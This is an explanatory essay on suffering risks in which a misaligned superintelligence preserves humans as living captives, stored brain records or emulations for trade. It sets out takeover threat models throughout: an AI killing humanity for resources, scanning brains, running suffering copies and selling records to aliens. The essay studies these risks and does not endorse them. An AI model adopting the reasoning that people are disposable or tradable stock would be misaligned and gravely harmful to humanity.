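# Suffering-Risk Scenarios in Which a Misaligned AI Preserves Humans

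## What suffering risks are, and why preserved humans are discussed among them

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible outcome with severe suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) gives roughly this definition and argues that such outcomes deserve about as much attention as extinction risk, the risk that every human dies. Both risks come up mainly in writing about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. The worry in both cases is a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject.

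In most arguments about misaligned superintelligence, everyone dies. Fewer writers consider what happens if the AI keeps some or all humans for a very long time, perhaps as a living population under its control or as data about their brains. These humans might be comfortable, but they might also suffer with no way out, not even death, which is why writers on suffering risks (s-risks) discuss them.

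Preserved humans are a secondary subject in that writing. Sotala and Gloor mostly discuss minds that an AI would create: worker programs that feel pain because pain steers them efficiently, or simulated people whom the AI studies and then deletes. The same motives could lead an AI to harm real humans. An AI that studies simulated people might base them on actual brains, and one that threatens to hurt minds to extort a rival might use existing people. Sotala and Gloor also describe "flawed realization", in which an AI gets human values mostly right but one error spoils the result. Other writers call this a near miss, and the people living in the resulting world could well be those the AI was built to serve.

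The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of a large project, agential ones involve deliberate harm, and natural ones occur without anyone's intervention. The suffering of preserved humans could be incidental or agential.

### From existential risk to suffering risk

The idea of suffering risks grew out of that of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He placed risks on a grid by scope, meaning the number of people affected, and by the severity of the harm. Extinction and one person's death are both terminal in severity, but extinction is global in scope rather than personal.

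Bostrom's 2013 version of the chart had room for a further degree of severity, "hellish", but he put no concrete outcome there. Sotala and Gloor filled the column in:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Human extinction | A "global hellscape" |
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Prolonged torture before death |

The column depends on there being states worse than death, which a person judges, or would judge, to be worse than being dead. Sotala and Gloor offer some evidence that such states exist for individuals. They cite a survey in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients questioned rated conditions such as permanent confinement to bed as worse than death, and they point to people who choose euthanasia where the law allows it. They concede that the patients had not necessarily experienced the conditions they were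 judging. For whole civilizations, their only support is an analogy with individuals.

It matters which version of the grid one uses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, reproduces a version of Bostrom's scale whose most severe level, "crushing", covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. A dead person and a person held in misery for a thousand years therefore fall in the same category. The chapter treats s-risks in an optional note, which suggests that current teaching gives the subject little attention.

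The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) credits the essayist Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk", or "s-risk", in 2013, and notes that Bostrom has written of a "hyper-existential catastrophe". The essay objects that "existential risk" lumps extinction together with futures full of suffering. It also shows that an s-risk need not be an existential risk. If some event added 10^25 unhappy beings to a future that already held 10^35 happy ones, it would be an s-risk on the essay's account, even though humanity would neither have died out nor lost much of its potential.

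A year later Sotala and Gloor separated three kinds of outcome:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers at hellish severity at some point in time, and the population is so large that this fraction alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. Everyone else may be happy.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, people whose lives consist mostly of suffering outnumber, at some point in time, people whose lives consist mostly of happiness.
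- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones over everyone who will ever live, so later improvements never make up for them.

An outcome can belong to more than one of these categories. The two "net" categories depend on the number of people, which makes them awkward to apply to preserved humans. If an AI killed all but a thousand people and made those thousand miserable, the outcome would technically be net suffering, though not astronomical. If it kept all eight billion people now alive in misery, with nobody else around, the outcome would be net suffering from the first day. Whether it would also be pan-generational depends on how the lives of people who have already died are counted. *The scope of human experience* (Fabiano and Clare, 2023) uses a figure of about 117 billion people ever born. If the total includes all of them, eight billion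 unhappy lives would turn it negative only if the earlier lives were already fairly close to even.

A count of unhappy lives doesn't reflect how long each person suffers, so someone who suffers for a million years counts the same as someone who suffers for forty. Long duration sets preservation apart from most other disasters, so it best fits the astronomical category, which weighs total suffering.

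### Why the default outcome is extinction

These scenarios require humans to survive, and there is a standard argument that they would not. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) summarizes it. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group known for its pessimism about superintelligence, said that none of the points were new. His conclusion that an AI would kill humans depends on the AI being completely indifferent to them.

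The first reason is that living things contain energy and useful matter. Soares recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. A little extra energy early on could speed up the AI's probes and let it reach galaxies that would otherwise recede out of range. The AI can take the far larger resources of asteroids and stars as well, so harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile as long as it yields more energy than the harvesting uses.

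Even an AI that never touched the Earth would probably have a use for the sun's energy. It might enclose the sun in a shell of collectors (a Dyson sphere) or take it apart, and either would freeze the Earth.

The last reason is that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to dispose of the humans than to monitor them forever while they try to evade it.

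People often object that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares replies that this is partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow, and that horse numbers fell sharply once cars arrived. Horses remain largely because some people like them. He thinks a superintelligence would likewise trade with humans only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

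None of this requires that keeping humans alive take many resources. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 post, calculates that leaving the Earth its sunlight would require the AI to give up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sun's output, the same share as $77 out of a $170 billion fortune. The post argues that billionaires do not hand out $77 merely because they would never miss it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under Soares's post, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that when so few resources are at stake, even a very faint preference for or against humans would decide what happens to them. Another commenter disputed the rivalry point, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans fed.

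A scenario in which humans survive must therefore depart from Soares's argument in one of only a few ways. The AI may not be indifferent to humans, because it has some regard for them or some wish to harm them. Or it may be indifferent but find humans worth more intact than as raw material, for example because someone might trade for them or because it wants to learn from them. It could also keep humans in a different form, such as files describing their brains, which need no sunlight and cannot build a rival AI.

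Soares accepts some of this. In the same comments, he called it "plausible" that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, and "moderately likely" that it would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He added that he would not count an AI's improved imitation of humanity as humanity's survival.

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement that discusses survival scenarios one by one. Its *Resources for Chapter 5* makes two main arguments. One is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, which answers the idea that an AI would find them useful. The other is that an AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly, which answers the idea that it would be kind. Another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*,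 treats survival as a set of niche cases and calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, criticize that confidence, complaining that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint is fair as far as it goes, but it applies at least as strongly to the survival scenarios. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the arguments that one might preserve humans rest on speculation, as do the arguments that it might not.

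### Body, record and emulation

People who agree that an AI "might keep humans around" can mean very different things by it, such as towns under surveillance where life goes on much as before, or humans stored as data on a hard drive. There are at least three cases to distinguish.

An AI may keep people alive in their biological bodies. They would need food, warmth and air, would age unless the AI prevented it, and could suffer in all the ways people do now. Soares's three reasons apply fully to this case.

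A brain record is stored data describing a person's brain in enough detail to rebuild or run it. While the record is in storage, nothing is being computed, so it has no experiences.

An emulation is a record of a brain run as a program, so that it thinks and reacts. Whether it would also feel anything is disputed. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that digital minds might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, but that this position is controversial. If emulations can suffer, the AI can increase the number of sufferers by copying them, which it cannot do with bodies.

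*Digital Immortality*, a paper about gathering information on living people so that a future AI can reconstruct them, quotes a similar distinction from the Terasem movement, between a "mindfile", the data about a person, and the "mindware" that would bring it to life. Both distinctions separate inert data from a running program, but a mindfile need not come from the brain, and a reconstruction from diaries and recordings might be a different person with similar habits. According to the paper, directly uploading a mind is impossible at present.

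The distinction between the three forms affects how one reads other people's claims. An AI could kill every human body and keep records of all eight billion people, which would be extinction in the ordinary sense but preservation in another. Soares counts this as death. He says that if fire consumes the bodies of you and everyone you love, "you died" is a fair description whatever exotic afterlife follows. Others in the same discussion objected that most people would not take "everyone dies" to include cases where they live on with a small share of the resources. A stated probability that AI "kills everyone" can therefore include many scenarios in which humans are preserved.

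### When keeping humans would count as an s-risk

An s-risk requires suffering that is both severe and enormous in amount, so an AI takeover is not necessarily one. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, other than through bargains with humans that the AIs largely honour. Any survivors would be powerless, and the future would probably be much worse than it might have been. But powerless people can lead tolerable lives, and if they did, their situation would not be an s-risk however long it lasted.

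How much is enormous? One can get a first idea from life-years. Fabiano and Clare, who did their research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, multiplied the births in each historical period by the life expectancy of the time and arrived at 3.7 trillion human life-years. MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life in order of birth, a passage that *Some attempts to feel the size of the future* quotes; it would take "almost four trillion years". If an AI keeps eight billion people for T years, they pass that total when

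8 × 10^9 × T > 3.7 × 10^12, which gives T > about 460 years.

That is roughly the time since the reign of Elizabeth I. The figure could easily be lower. Fabiano and Clare get 2.5 trillion life-years when they assume shorter prehistoric lives, which lowers T to about 310 years. Their method also counts years that people now alive have yet to live. Leaving out everyone born since 1950 lowers T from 460 to about 390 years. Few people live past a hundred, so to preserve humans for that long, the AI would have to extend lives greatly or let new generations replace the old.

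Years lived are a poor measure of suffering, because the calculation compares people who suffer the whole time with ancestors who suffered some of it. If severe suffering filled a tenth of past human life, an illustrative figure, the threshold drops to 46 years. Fabiano and Clare provide a real but shaky comparison by estimating that people have spent nearly a quarter of all life-years in slavery. They print this as 850 million years, which must be a mistake for 850 billion if the fraction is right. Eight billion captives would match the corrected figure in a little over a century.

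However, the definition requires suffering that *vastly* exceeds the past total, and the AI might keep far fewer than eight billion people. In the table, "vastly" means a thousandfold, which is an arbitrary threshold, and the baseline is the full 3.7 trillion.

| Minds suffering continuously | Time to match all human life-years | Time to exceed them a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | 3.7 million years | 3.7 billion years |
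| 8 billion people | 460 years | 460,000 years |
| 8 billion emulations in 1,000 copies each | under 6 months | 460 years |

Counting animals raises the threshold because Sotala and Gloor's baseline is all suffering on Earth, and they cite a US National Research Council committee's view that at least all vertebrates should count as capable of pain. The Center on Long-Term Risk puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 10 billion a year in 1970 and 70 billion by 2020. If the number rose steadily, the total over those fifty years was about two trillion, roughly seventeen times the number of humans ever born, though many of the animals lived only weeks or months. Wild animals have been suffering for hundreds of millions of years, and any estimate of their total suffering is a guess. If all animal suffering came to a thousand times the human total, eight billion people would need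 460,000 years to match it.

On that reading, a planet of miserable captives might last longer than our species has existed and still not qualify. Grey and Segerie instead compare the suffering with that in human history, which brings the threshold back to centuries. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay compares it with the suffering one should expect in the future, so whether the captives' suffering qualifies depends on how much other suffering is expected. If the AI also fills galaxies with suffering workers, eight billion humans would account for a tiny share of the total.

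But copying preserved humans as emulations could make the total suffering much larger. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If that many minds suffered for one year, the total would be about 2.7 trillion times all the life-years in human history, and far more than most guesses about animals. This assumes that emulations can suffer and that identical copies count separately, and people dispute both. If the assumptions hold, the number of humans the AI preserved hardly matters. A single record would be enough if the AI had some reason to run it that many times, and records it never ran would add nothing to the total.

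## Humans kept as stored brain records

Preserving only a description of people would take an AI the fewest resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to care about preserving its history, and that one that did care would not need living people, according to *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It might preserve human brains "in amber", or keep a digital file of how their atoms were arranged, as a record of what Earth was once like.

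They cannot rule out that a superintelligence would keep such records, and they mention "exotic scenarios" in which it runs emulations of people "every once in a while". They give no probabilities for these scenarios and say only that such endings are mostly not happy. In the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living, the AI first stores a record of them and later sells it to aliens.

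The closest real technique to preserving people "in amber" is to fix the brain with chemicals and then cool it. An AI could keep the tissue and extract the information from it later, or extract the information first, store it as a file, and discard the tissue.

### What a record would cost to keep

Soares's three reasons for expecting an AI to kill humans do not apply to a stored brain record, which needs no food or air and uses no computing power until somebody runs it.

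In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares how much of its eventual resources an AI would give up to preserve humans in different ways. Leaving the Earth intact would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry destroys the biosphere would take less, and most of the loss would come from delaying the AI's expansion by perhaps a month. Keeping people only as emulations might take a trillionth. Greenblatt does not give an estimate for records that nobody runs, but they should take even less.

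One can put a rough mass on them. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, estimated how much data it would take to list every synapse in a human brain, a synapse being a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. In one of his simpler versions, each entry takes 25 bytes, enough to say which neurons the synapse joins, where it is and how large it is. He assumes 86 billion neurons. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, and halving the product so as not to count each synapse from both sides, the total is

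0.5 × 86 × 10^9 × 1,000 × 25 bytes ≈ 1.08 × 10^15 bytes,

or about one petabyte. Eight billion people at a petabyte each make 8 × 10^24 bytes, which is eight yottabytes.

In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported storing data in synthetic DNA at a density of 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, DNA holding eight yottabytes, or one petabyte for each of eight billion people, would weigh about 37 tonnes, roughly as much as a loaded articulated lorry. Ordinary hard disks would take up far more space but would still be feasible. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives a 2023 price of about $11 per terabyte. At that price, storage would cost $11,000 per person, or $88 trillion for everybody, which is somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year.

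One petabyte per brain is near the low end of Nowinski's range. With 10,000 synapses per neuron and a fuller description of each, one brain takes about 20 petabytes, and the DNA needed to store everyone's brain records would weigh about 740 tonnes.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that the raw microscope images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about two million times the petabyte in the example. Stored as DNA, the images of all eight billion brains would weigh 70 to 110 million tonnes, while the brains themselves weigh only about 10 million tonnes. An AI that did not yet know which details to keep would therefore do better to store the brain tissue rather than the images.

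A literal file of "how our atoms used to be arranged" would be larger still. A brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms, so at ten bytes per atom, storing an uncompressed list for one person would take nearly 5,000 tonnes of DNA. Much of the brain is water, whose exact arrangement surely doesn't matter, so the AI could omit most of the list, but somebody would first have to work out which parts to omit.

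Scanning the brains would probably cost much more than storing the results. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) extrapolates from existing projects to estimate that mapping one human brain with electron microscopes would cost $20 to $59 trillion. A superintelligence would presumably find a cheaper method, but soon after a takeover it might not have enough scanners for billions of people. It could keep people alive until it had enough, or chemically preserve their brains and scan them later.

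A commenter under Greenblatt's post objected to his use of fractions, because a billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy, which the AI would want to use for something else. The objection is much weaker for a few dozen tonnes of DNA. But if keeping humans alive would also use very little of what the AI owns, an AI that cares enough to save records might as well save the people, who would generally prefer it. Records are possible because they need few resources, but that doesn't show that an AI would choose them over living humans or over keeping nothing.

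### How far brain scanning has come

Nobody can yet make a brain record of a human or any other mammal, but researchers can map which neurons connect to which. To make this map, called a connectome, they fix a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

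The largest finished map is of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced it in September 2026 as the largest brain map to date. It covers the brain and the nerve cord, which together have about 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about half a million times as many. Some unfinished maps contain more cells. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection of the larval zebrafish brain* (2025) presents a fish larva with over 180,000 cell bodies and 30 million synapses. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues report only small samples:

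| Animal | Size of the map | Share of the brain | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 neurons | The whole nervous system | About ten finished maps |
| Fruit fly (male) | 166,000 neurons | The whole brain and nerve cord | Finished |
| Zebrafish larva | Over 180,000 cell bodies | The whole brain and part of the spinal cord | Correction still under way in 2025 |
| Mouse | 120,000 neurons | About 0.2% | A small fraction corrected |
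| Human | 16,000 neurons | 0.00007% | 104 neurons fully corrected |

The human sample is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, so a whole brain would take more than a million samples of that size. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping fell from $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm in the 1980s to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, well under the earlier extrapolation, although human neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a fish larva.

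Even a perfect connectome, which gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, would leave a lot out. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that a simulation also needs the strength of each synapse, the delay it adds and the electrical properties of each cell. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine these properties. A connectome also leaves out hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which of these a faithful emulation would need.

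Recording a living brain could fill some of the gaps, but no one has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain, usually for minutes or hours and too slowly to capture individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep such recordings extremely difficult in mammals. Anyone who wanted to emulate a human would have to infer how the brain behaves from its structure, and no one has solved that problem either.

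These gaps explain why they separate simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original system, while an emulation must produce them by the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but when asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the actual memory or report that there was none.

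Existing fly models fall in between. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of a fly's brain that gave every neuron identical properties and scaled the strength of every connection by a single constant. It still predicted activity in circuits for feeding and grooming. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, claimed to have attached a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published code followed Shiu's model and that the company had not released the new part, which linked the model to the body.

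After the map of the male fly's brain came out, hobbyists connected it to video games. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* explains that in one project the developers themselves decided which cells stood for which game commands. Some onlookers worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies" and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The first claim follows from what the models leave out, but the second also depends on what consciousness requires, which Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

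These limits need not apply to a superintelligence, but they show that "keeping a record of humanity" could mean very different things. An AI that wanted a relic of Earth might be satisfied with wiring diagrams that nobody could ever run. Such files would not be brain records in the sense used here, and nobody could suffer because of them.

### Whether a stored record feels anything

Even if the AI stores enough detail, nearly every theory of consciousness implies that a record on a disk or in a vial of DNA feels nothing.

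Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury, produces distress and leads to attempts to make it stop. A stored brain record that is not being run has no such state. Biological views tie experience to living tissue, which a stored record does not contain.

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure in a physical system. A quantity called phi measures how much the system's parts constrain one another's past and future states beyond what they would do separately. The theory allows a brain whose neurons are all silent to be conscious, as long as they *could* fire and affect each other. A chemically fixed brain doesn't meet that condition, since its neurons can no longer react to anything, and neither do the marks on a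 disk, which hardly affect one another.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a possible exception when he argued that, on a loose enough notion of computing, any ordinary object can be described as running any program. A file would then already be running a mind, and so would a rock. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, replied that running a program requires parts that would have behaved differently if the inputs had been different. Most philosophers accept some reply like this, and without one the idea of computation means very little.

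A person in storage does not get bored or feel that they are waiting. If the AI ran the record after a million years, the emulation would remember the scan as having just happened.

### Whether an emulation would feel anything

Once the record is running, the theories disagree.

Functionalists say that an emulation would feel what the person would have felt, provided it reproduces the relevant organization of the brain. Chalmers defends this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work. The person's behaviour never changes, because every part still sends the same signals. If the finished silicon brain felt nothing, experience must either have vanished when a single chip went in or have faded gradually while the person kept insisting that colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes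 that the experience would remain.

The argument is good but not decisive. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. For example, some patients who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. The argument also begins with chips wired together like neurons, so extending it to a program running on an ordinary computer requires another step.

Defenders of biological views reject even the first part. John Searle argued that brains produce consciousness through their particular physical powers, as stomachs produce digestion. In his view, a program that describes those powers does not have them, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The usual reply is that simulating some processes does reproduce them. A simulated calculator, for example, really does add. No experiment has settled whether feeling is more like digestion or addition.

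According to integrated information theory, whether running a brain record produces experience depends on the hardware. In a 2015 paper, *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Christof Koch argued that a conventional computer could simulate a human brain in full detail and have almost no experience. In their view, consciousness depends on how physical circuits affect one another, and a computer's circuits stay the same whatever program it runs. A machine whose physical connections resembled the brain's could be conscious. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience. If the theory is right, two AIs could run the same record on different hardware and produce suffering in one case but not the other.

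Asking an emulation whether it is in pain would not show whether it feels anything, because an accurate emulation would report pain whenever the original person would have, even if it felt nothing.

If emulations can suffer, how much they suffer depends on how long the AI runs them. Suppose it ran each of eight billion records for one day per century, which is one way to read "every once in a while". Matching all past human life-years would then take about 17 million years, rather than the 460 needed if the records ran continuously, even if every one of those days were bad.

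### Whether it would be the same person

The philosopher Derek Parfit approached this question by imagining a machine that scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers stepping into the machine. In a second version, the machine leaves the traveller alive, and he can talk to his replica by video link. The traveller then learns that the scan has damaged his heart and that he will die in a few days.

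In the second case, the traveller and the replica are on different planets, so it is hard to say that they are the same person. Parfit concluded that identity matters less than people suppose, and that what matters is psychological connection, meaning that someone in the future has the right links to one's memories, intentions and character. On his view, having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, even when the replica is not the same person. It would also be about as bad, so someone who expects an AI to mistreat their copies would have roughly as much to dread as if they expected to be mistreated themselves.

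*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) gives arguments for and against the idea that a person survives being uploaded. If a scanner copies someone without harming them, the copy seems to be a different person because the original is still there, and destroying the original a second later should not change that. On the other side, if one percent of a brain is replaced each month, it seems plausible that the person survives each month, and so survives the whole process. If the months shrink to seconds, the procedure looks very much like scanning someone and destroying the brain. Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest route but is unsure whether a person would survive fast destructive uploading. An AI recording the whole population would probably use the fast destructive method, and all current methods of mapping synapses are destructive.

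Others hold that a person is a living organism and so ends when the body dies. In a 2020 survey by Chalmers and David Bourget, roughly half of the philosophers who answered regarded uploading as death and about a quarter regarded it as survival.

Copying makes it harder to say whether an emulation is the same person as the original. If an AI ran a thousand emulations from one record, they could not all be the original person, because they would not be the same person as one another. The total amount of suffering does not depend on who they are, since a thousand minds would be in pain either way. Identity determines whose suffering it is, which matters to someone wondering whether to fear this for themselves.

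| What the AI does with the record | Functionalist views: does anyone feel it? | Biological views: does anyone feel it? | Integrated information theory: does anyone feel it? | Is it the original person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores it and never runs it | No | No | No | No one is there |
| Runs it on a conventional computer | Yes, if detailed enough | No | Almost nothing | Yes if psychological connection is enough, no if the body must continue |
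| Runs it on hardware wired like a brain | Yes, if detailed enough | No | Possibly | The same |
| Builds a living brain from it | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same |

The table assumes a single copy. If there were several, most people who think psychological connection is enough to make a copy the same person would stop calling the copies that and would say, as Parfit did, that they have what matters in survival. Someone who is certain that no program can feel pain still has to consider the last row, in which an AI uses the record to grow a brain.

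### Whether preserved people count as dead

Legal definitions of death generally depend on the permanent loss of circulation or brain function, so the law would count people as dead if all that remained of them was a file. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a different standard, information-theoretic death. Under this standard, a person is dead only when the structures that held their memory and personality are so damaged that no technology could ever recover that information. People whose brains an AI had recorded in enough detail would then be alive in a sense, or at least not yet dead, even if the AI never ran the records.

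Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who buy the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes. They have little patience with the question of whether it would still be technically true that "everyone died", and leave it for the humans in the "alien zoo" to debate.

When estimating what fraction of people an AI takeover would kill, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person consented to it or would be fine with it on reflection. A person might object to uploading itself or to what happens to them afterwards. He treats drastic changes to someone's mind similarly, so if an AI rewired someone to approve of it without their informed consent, that person would also count as dead.

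The rule has the advantage that nobody has to solve the problem of personal identity first, because each person's considered judgement decides whether they have been killed. But it also means that an AI could do exactly the same thing to two sisters and kill only the one who would not accept life as an emulation.

Greenblatt's count also treats two very different fates as death. It includes people whom the AI destroyed without a trace, and it includes emulations that are awake, miserable and would never have agreed to this. That is reasonable for his purpose, since he wanted to know how many people would lose what they cared about, and he notes separately that outcomes worse than death are possible. But the count doesn't show whether the "dead" can still suffer, which is what matters most to anyone interested in suffering risks.

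Greenblatt counts extinction as every human dying within 300 years of a takeover. This definition does not clearly cover stored brain records that nobody runs. If an AI stored everyone in the first year after a takeover and ran them all happily in the thousandth, it is unclear whether humanity would count as extinct or alive during the centuries in storage.

### People who choose brain preservation today

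Organizations such as Alcor in Arizona already preserve people's brains after legal death, in the hope that future technology will revive them. A few hundred people are in storage worldwide. Their situation is close to the "amber" case, except that they chose to be preserved and no AI was involved.

Choosing brain preservation makes little difference if a takeover comes while the person is alive, because an AI that wanted records could scan them along with everyone else. The choice matters if they die first. As far as anyone knows, no later AI could revive someone whose brain has decayed or burned, but it might be able to revive someone whose brain was preserved. Preservation therefore gives a person a chance at a good revival, together with some risk of a bad one.

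Leaving aside the fee, preservation is worth choosing if *pG* is greater than *qB*, where *p* is the chance of a good revival, *G* is how good it would be, *q* is the chance of a bad revival, and *B* is how bad it would be. Staying dead counts as zero. Nobody has reliable values for any of these four quantities. If revived people can live for thousands of years, both *G* and *B* become very large, and a small *q* is no longer enough reason to ignore *qB*.

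Views about consciousness affect both the possible benefits and the possible harms of being stored as a brain record. Someone who thinks that emulations feel nothing has nothing to fear or gain from being run on a computer, and should care only about revival in a living brain. A functionalist, who thinks an emulation could be conscious, can hope to wake up as one but also has to worry about who will run it.

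Preserved people also give up the ability to change their minds. They can leave instructions, such as not to be revived as an emulation, or to have their tissue destroyed under certain conditions. Human custodians might honour these instructions if they had time. An AI that had just taken over would have no particular reason to honour them, although on Soares's argument it would most likely use the stored brains for their atoms, as it would everything else on Earth.

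## Humans kept as goods to trade

An AI with no interest in humans might still keep their brain records if it thought that somebody would one day buy them. This is the survival story that Yudkowsky and Soares find most plausible, though not a happy one, and in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* it runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI records people's brains before or while it kills them.
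2. It sends out probes to harvest every star they can reach.
3. Somewhere far away, the probes meet an alien civilization with a superintelligence of its own to defend it.
4. The aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth.
5. They run the people in it as emulations, for purposes of their own.

The aliens' superintelligence matters because an AI that met defenceless aliens could take what it wanted, as it did on Earth, and would not need to sell them anything.

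The AI might not meet aliens for a long time. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, reasoning that if they were more common, some would already have conquered the Earth. At a distance of 100 million light years, if both sides set out now at close to the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. The AI would have to recopy the records many times before then.

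A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would want humans if the AI itself does not. The commenter suggested that there may be many alien civilizations, so some could care about humans even if the average one does not, and the AI would need only one customer.

The AI would be selling people as information, so it could sell a copy and keep the original. It could sell the same person to a hundred buyers, each of whom could make and sell more copies. The economist Kenneth Arrow noted that buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying. An AI might get around this problem by offering a few people as samples.

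### When keeping stock is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that anyone ever buys the records, *V* the price, and *C* everything the AI gives up to make and keep them. An AI that simply wants as many resources as possible should keep the records if

*pV* > *C*.

Storage adds very little to *C*. At the densities in the previous section, DNA holding everyone's records would weigh between 37 and 740 tonnes, or about 1,000 tonnes with some spare copies. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across weighs about a billion tonnes. If a sale would bring the AI one such asteroid, it should keep the records as long as the chance of a sale were above roughly one in a million.

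Delay could lose an AI far more resources than storage would use. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of everything reachable. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, an hour's delay loses about 34 million stars. In the table, the loss from delay is based on Ord's estimate, and the other numbers are only illustrative.

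| What the AI keeps | What it gives up | Price needed if the chance of a sale is 1 in 1,000 | Price needed if the chance is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, made without delaying anything | 1,000 tonnes of material | 1 million tonnes | 1 billion tonnes (the asteroid) |
| Records, made with an hour's delay | 34 million stars | A third of a galaxy | 340 galaxies |
| Living people, with a month's delay | A quarter of a galaxy | 250 galaxies | 250,000 galaxies |

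In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that an AI would lose a month by keeping the Earth livable. He estimates that sparing people would lose it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources in total, a range that includes the quarter of a galaxy. That fraction is tiny, but it is hard to imagine aliens paying 250 galaxies for some humans. The prospect of a sale is therefore a poor reason to keep anyone alive, though it is a decent reason to make records in spare time.

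Matolcsi doubts that an AI would lose so much by delaying. It has good reason to think for a while before launching probes it might lose control of, and it could scan people in the meantime using few extra resources.

The condition also assumes a patient seller. An AI that discounted the future by a ten-thousandth of one percent a year would value a payment due in 50 million years at about 2 × 10^-22 of its face value, and would probably not keep humans to trade for it. The AI Soares has in mind cares about galaxies it will not reach for billions of years, so its discount rate must be far lower.

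Even an AI willing to wait for a buyer might not keep everyone. It could also sell whales, languages and the contents of libraries, and a buyer who wanted to know what humans were like might be satisfied with a few thousand of them. If scanning each additional person took any effort, the AI could stop at that number.

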